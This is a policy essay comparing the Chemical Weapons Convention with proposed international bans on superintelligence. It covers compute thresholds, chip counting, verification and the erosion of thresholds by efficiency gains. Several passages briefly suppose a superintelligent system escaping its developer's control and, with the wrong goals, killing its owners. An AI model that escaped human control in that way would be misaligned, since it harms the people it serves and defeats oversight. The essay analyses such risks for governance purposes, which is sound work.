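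Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as training methods improved, and his draft has states review them in Geneva at least once a year. A new international agency would adjust them and verify compliance, and could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The Convention's members had the OPCW from the start, but under Miotti's draft states would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating the new agency. Until the agency existed, each government would report its own large concentrations of chips, and no international body would have the power to check these reports.

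The draft also lists no permitted purposes. It encourages states to share the benefits of safe AI, but it would ban a medical model above 10²⁴ FLOP just like any other model above that threshold.

### The pause button and the public statement

In *Toward a global regime for compute governance* (2025), Ananthi Al Ramiah, Raymond Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", meant to prevent developers from training dangerously powerful systems by restricting access to computing power. Their tools include chips with built-in limits on computation, a system for tracking chips and their users, export controls, licences and caps on chip production. They treat the OPCW as a model, along with nuclear non-proliferation and the distribution of vaccines during the pandemic.

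This is a policy framework rather than a draft treaty. Unlike Article I of MIRI's agreement, it treats the broad test as an aim and applies its proposed controls to inputs, so it resembles the OPCW's routine inspections more than the general purpose criterion.

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement does not specify any inputs, such as chips or an amount of computation, that would trigger the ban.

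### The counterparts

The table matches the main parts of the Convention with their nearest equivalents in the four longer texts. "Gap" marks a part with no real equivalent.

| Part of the Convention | EU AI Act | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, based on purpose | **Gap:** duties for risky models, but no ban on them | Superintelligence "by any means", and steps towards it | Human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous AI | **Gap:** an aim of preventing dangerous training, not a treaty ban |
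| Closed list of permitted purposes | **Gap:** exempt fields, including defence and scientific research | Exemptions that officials grant for training, none for superintelligence | **Gap:** limits apply whatever the purpose | Licences for access to computing power |
| Lists (the Schedules) | Published list of models with systemic risk | Whitelist of training methods, and categories of restricted research | **Gap:** only a general definition of advanced hardware | Tracking of chips, components and users |
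| Quantities | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and 16 H100-equivalents | 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP | Caps on computation and chip production |
| Inspectorate | European Commission, through its AI Office | Coalition Technical Body, with American and Chinese inspectors | **Gap:** an agency that states have yet to negotiate | A body for which the OPCW is a model |
| Amendment | Commission changes the threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects | Technical body changes limits, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Yearly review by states, with later changes by the future agency | **Gap:** no treaty text to amend |

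## Does the chemical model fit a ban on superintelligence?

Campaigners for a treaty on superintelligence often cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that governments could agree on one. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, made a more modest claim in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He argued that governments had done similar things before "to some extent", and warned his audience not to conclude that a ban would be easy.

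It is harder to say whether the Convention's design, a broad ban backed by lists and quantities, would suit AI. The design has clear advantages for a technology that changes quickly. But its central test is what people intend to use a chemical for, and Scher and his colleagues most fear a disaster that nobody intends.

### What a drafter would gain

A broad ban does not require its drafters to predict the technology. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a narrower ban. Before the First World War, European governments outlawed poison gas only if it was released by projectiles. Germany released its chlorine at Ypres from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre consider technically allowable. The general purpose criterion has no such loophole, and a ban on superintelligence "by any means" would likewise cover training methods that nobody has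 invented yet.

Governments took a similar approach to blinding lasers. The protocol on these weapons bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre judge that the protocol has worked so far.

Lists and quantities give inspectors something to count. This matters for AI because a system's abilities lie in its software, which a government could change after the inspectors left. Cold War negotiators had a comparable problem with missiles, since other countries could see a missile but not what it carried. Several treaties therefore limited whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, although negotiators were mainly worried about nuclear ones.

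AI chips are also fairly easy to spot in large numbers. According to Scher, one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizeable town. He guesses that about three factories make the main processors for the world's AI chips.

The Convention's third advantage is that states can change the Schedules without ratifying an amendment. An AI treaty could put its compute thresholds in a similar annex, though this would help only if the members could agree on changes quickly enough.

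### What studies of earlier treaties found

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements: nuclear inspections, the START treaties between the United States and Russia, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls. It examines each one's purpose, powers and decision-making, and how it dealt with a member that broke the rules.

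The clearest lesson Wasil and colleagues draw is that an AI agreement would need strong verification, perhaps including on-site inspections, challenge inspections and continuous monitoring. From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees, in breach of a treaty that had no inspectors, and other governments learned its scale from defectors.

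Their use of the OPCW as evidence is less convincing. They write that its authority to conduct challenge inspections played a crucial role in its effectiveness, but no state is publicly known to have requested one. The OPCW's record is better evidence about routine inspections and investigations after an attack.

They also found that it is hard to keep treaties up to date with new technology, so an AI body would need its own technical experts. It might attract members by sharing the benefits of safe AI, as the OPCW does by supporting peaceful chemistry. Enforcement was a common weakness. The OPCW and the nuclear inspectors depend largely on the UN Security Council to act on serious violations, and a veto there can protect the violator, as happened with Syria.

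Lamberth and Scharre argue that governments decide whether to accept limits on a weapon by weighing its military value against how horrible or destabilising they think it is. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet several governments have kept them because they are uniquely useful. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), an earlier and longer version of the study, draws on work by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

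On this account, the Convention is a discouraging precedent for a ban on superintelligence. Governments gave up chemical weapons partly because they could do without them, but a government that expected to control a superintelligence would expect an enormous military advantage from it.

Other parts of the study are more encouraging for a ban on superintelligence. Complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Agreements are easier when only a few countries are needed to make them work, and the United States and China lead in AI. It may also be easier to ban a weapon before armed forces rely on it. Lamberth and Scharre were writing about military AI in general, and they consider a total ban on it unworkable. But they think states could prohibit particular applications if everyone knew which ones the ban covered and could check that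 others were complying.

### An accident has no purpose

Suppose a company builds a superintelligent system to design medicines. Under a ban modelled on Article II, the company's purpose would count as peaceful. If it lost control of the system and people died, it might be responsible for a disaster, like a railway whose chlorine tanker ruptured, but it would not have made a weapon. The condition on types and quantities would not rule out the project either, because an ambitious medical project could plausibly need a lot of computing power.

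An AI ban therefore has to forbid an outcome, as MIRI's draft does when it defines superintelligence by what the system could do. But inspectors would have to apply that definition before the system existed. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what trained systems can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training. Chemists have an easier task, because they can test a few milligrams of a new compound before anyone makes a tonne.

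Inspectors could test a model partway through training. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject such tests as the main trigger for a pause, because tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones. A model that passes one test might also gain a new ability before the next.

Both proposals therefore use computation as a proxy for capability. The Convention's condition on quantities similarly uses the amount of a chemical to judge its intended purpose, but computation is a weaker proxy. A tonne of sarin is too much for medical research in any decade, whereas what a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can do also depends on how good the training methods were.

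The substitute is also crude, because the presumption in MIRI's draft would apply even to a developer that trained an oversized weather model without an exemption. Scher and colleagues favour a low limit because they think setting it too high would do massive harm. A low limit is reasonable if they are right about the danger, but it would make the ban much broader than its stated target.

An intention test would still be somewhat useful. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass people at all cognitive tasks. Under a rule against seeking to develop superintelligence, such a statement would be evidence of a breach. But a company could remove the statement from its website and continue the same work.

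### More like chlorine than sarin

Sarin has almost no civilian use, so governments could control it strictly without much harm to industry. Computing power is useful almost everywhere, which makes it more like chlorine. Some writers on AI overlook that the Convention also has to deal with widely used chemicals.

Al Ramiah and colleagues write that chemical weapons themselves "are not dual-use", although they accept that many of the precursors, factories and equipment are. The claim is true by definition, because chemicals that serve a permitted purpose fall outside Article II's definition of a chemical weapon, but it is false of the substances themselves. Chlorine has permitted uses, and it was dropped on Douma without first being converted into another chemical.

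In a Hoover Institution article on autonomous weapons, Lena Trabucco, a military studies scholar at the University of Copenhagen, similarly writes that chemical agents "could be clearly identified and banned", whereas AI is a collection of technologies with civilian and military uses. Laboratories can identify a chemical, such as the tear gas in a Ukrainian trench, but identifying it does not alone establish that it is a weapon.

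Trabucco makes a stronger point when she writes that inspectors could count and destroy chemical stockpiles, while algorithms leave few physical traces. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly places the Convention among the rules for "kinetic" technologies and treats information technologies, which are intangible, as a separate group. This difference is a good reason to doubt that inspectors could find a forbidden algorithm, but it is a weaker objection to counting chips, which are physical objects.

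AI chips are easier to track than chlorine. Chlorine is widely available, and an attacker needs only a few cylinders. An H100 chip cost about $30,000 in 2025, and developers need thousands of such chips to train a leading model. Lamberth and Scharre point out that controls on computing power could work even if some chips escaped them, because a violator would need so many.

Inspectors would still have to distinguish permitted uses of the same chips, such as running an existing model, from forbidden ones, such as training a new one. Scher describes a way to do this without asking about anyone's purpose. Groups of chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange data, while groups running a finished model hardly need to communicate. Slow connections between the groups would therefore obstruct training but still allow finished models to run. He cautions that this research is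 at an early stage, and that better methods of training across separate sites could defeat the restriction.

A finished model is much harder to contain than a gas because anyone with a copy can make more, whereas a chlorine cylinder is empty after one attack. Lamberth and Scharre note that Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto an internet forum, and that open-source equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so controls on chips are most useful before training ends.

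### When one breach is too many

The OPCW's investigators blamed the Syrian air force for the chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita more than nine years after it happened. The finding could still help prosecutors, and the Convention had survived the violation. Scher and colleagues believe that a successful attempt to build superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If they are right, a ban would have to prevent every such attempt from succeeding, and an investigation afterwards would be useless.

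Few treaties could meet that standard. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. Small risks also add up. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that a secret project would succeed, the chance of at least one success in 30 years would be

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 per cent.

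The 1 per cent is invented for illustration, but the 30 years is realistic, since the draft's halt could last for decades.

The best reply is that MIRI's draft also forbids the steps leading to superintelligence. Hiding chips, failing to report a training run and doing prohibited research would all be breaches, and the parties could investigate and correct them much as the OPCW follows up a discrepancy at a chemical plant. This works if the limits are far enough below the dangerous level for the parties to discover a breach in time. But nobody knows where that level is, and Scher compares continued AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog.

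The drafters also took some risk to make the agreement more acceptable and preserve the benefits of existing AI. They would let people keep using AI chips under supervision, so a government that openly abandoned the agreement would already have the hardware to start training. If countries instead destroyed their chips and dismantled the supply chain, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more.

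The book website's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* cites nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for verification. The biological treaty is an odd choice because it has no inspectors. Like MIRI's draft, the page accepts that signatories might have to use military force against a country determined to continue.

All of this assumes that the first failure would be irreversible. If people could contain and repair the damage from an early superintelligence, the Convention would be a much better model, because investigators and courts would have time to act. But the case for such a strict ban would also be weaker.

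### What developers and governments would give up

In his talk, Scher volunteered several differences between AI and the subjects of earlier treaties. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most AI. People widely agree that chemical weapons are dangerous, but they disagree about AI. More powerful AI products are also more dangerous, and the expected benefits of AI are very large.

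To illustrate the commercial stakes, he compared Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025 with the market for ozone-depleting chemicals, which was worth roughly $10 billion when governments agreed to restrict them. The comparison is loose because it sets the value of a company against the size of a market, but AI companies would have far more to lose from a ban than chemical makers did.

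Private ownership alone need not prevent a treaty. Private companies made most of the chemicals that the Convention regulates, and the American industry association supported the treaty in 1987. But those companies accepted declarations and inspections so that they could keep their main business of selling plastics, dyes and medicines. Under MIRI's draft, a leading AI company could keep selling its existing models but would have to stop developing the more capable ones it expects its future profits to depend on.

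The usual reply is that superintelligence would be worthless to whoever built it. Scher argues that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too. Miotti (2026) similarly argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

This should persuade a government that thinks disaster is nearly certain. But a government that thinks it could keep control would see a gamble with a very large prize. Scher and colleagues themselves write that a superintelligence with the right goals might give its owner "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power".

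Researchers also disagree about the scale of the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of the researchers who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, but most put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance justifies a halt, since governments guard against much smaller risks in the nuclear industry. This is a strong argument for some precautions. Whether it justifies decades without more capable AI depends on how much good that AI would have done, and people who expect it to cure diseases will weigh the risk differently.

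Sharing benefits could make a ban more attractive to countries that have no leading AI company. Under MIRI's draft, only members could own AI chips, and they could keep running existing models. But this offers little to a country that already has the chips and expects to build superintelligence first.

### Twenty-seven months at a fixed threshold

After the attack on the Skripals in Salisbury on 4 March 2018, the Convention's members added new entries to Schedule 1, which took effect on 7 June 2020, 826 days (about 2.26 years) after the attack. At that pace, an AI treaty would take more than two years to lower its compute threshold.

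During that time, developers would learn to get more from the same computation. The threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and others. The amount of computation that the old methods would have needed for the same result is called effective compute. After 2.26 years, a fixed threshold would allow

3^2.26 ≈ 12

times as much effective compute as at the start. A developer that stayed just below a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model that would originally have needed 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

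The result is very sensitive to the annual rate. If efficiency improved sixfold a year instead, the figure would be

6^2.26 ≈ 57.

The sixfold rate is hypothetical and is twice the published estimate. A slower rate is also possible. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, an improvement of about 2.5-fold each year.

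The table shows how much effective compute a fixed threshold would allow after three different delays, as a multiple of the original amount.

| Delay | Halving every nine months | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the life of an emergency change under MIRI's draft | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| 600 days, from the first Novichok proposal to its entry into force | 4.6 | 6.1 | 19 |
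| 826 days, from the Salisbury attack to the amended list | 8 | 12 | 57 |

Even the threefold rate is an average of uneven past progress. The transformer alone brought roughly two years' progress at once. A halt on large training runs might slow future gains, because researchers would have fewer chances to test new methods at scale. But some newer systems perform better because they do more computation when answering a question, and a limit on training does not count that computation. Twelve times the effective compute also does not make a model twelve times as capable, and nobody knows how much effective compute would make a model dangerous.

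The comparison with Salisbury is also slightly unfair to the Convention, which banned Novichoks as weapons throughout those 27 months. MIRI's draft would likewise keep its general ban while the threshold was out of date. But an outdated threshold would do more harm in an AI treaty, because inspectors might have no way to prove that a training run below it was leading to superintelligence, whereas a prosecutor can show that someone put poison on a door handle.

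### How far the replies go

The simplest answer is to change the threshold faster. At the threefold rate, methods improve by about 9 per cent during the 30 days that an emergency change lasts under MIRI's draft, so such changes would easily keep pace with steady progress. But if the United States or China then refused to approve a change, the old limit would return. The drafters could reverse this default by having the threshold fall automatically each year unless the members agreed to keep it, much as a challenge inspection under the Convention goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it.

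Someone would also have to choose the new threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving models a broad set of tests and lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This is a better use of testing than trying to detect every danger, because it only requires a consistent measure of progress.

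Frequent changes would do little about a sudden invention, because officials could respond only after they learned of it. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well. One precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act, which treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it comes into existence, even if a private citizen thought of it. But Scher considers it unclear whether the US Constitution allows this, since the main court case ended before a higher court could rule.

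Scher also calls the verification of a research ban a "question mark". He estimates that the top AI companies employ 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff, but that about 100,000 people are relevant if hardware companies and others are included. If AI systems did most of the research, watching people would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to find out whether anyone was using an existing model to improve AI. They would then face the Convention's problem of judging what someone is using a lawful thing for.

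The remaining reply is to count chips, so that nobody can train a large model in secret, whatever the official threshold is. This is the most practical of the three, but efficiency gains weaken it too. After 27 months of threefold annual gains, the sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could do in two months what now takes them two years. To offset those gains, the parties would have to cut the limit from sixteen chips to one or two.

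Scher already doubts that governments could reliably find small data centres. The version of the treaty he presented in August 2025 set the limit at eight chips. The published draft sets it at sixteen but says eight may prove necessary. At the threefold rate, lowering the limit from sixteen to eight would offset less than eight months of progress. Unless the restrictions on research worked, the limit would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years.
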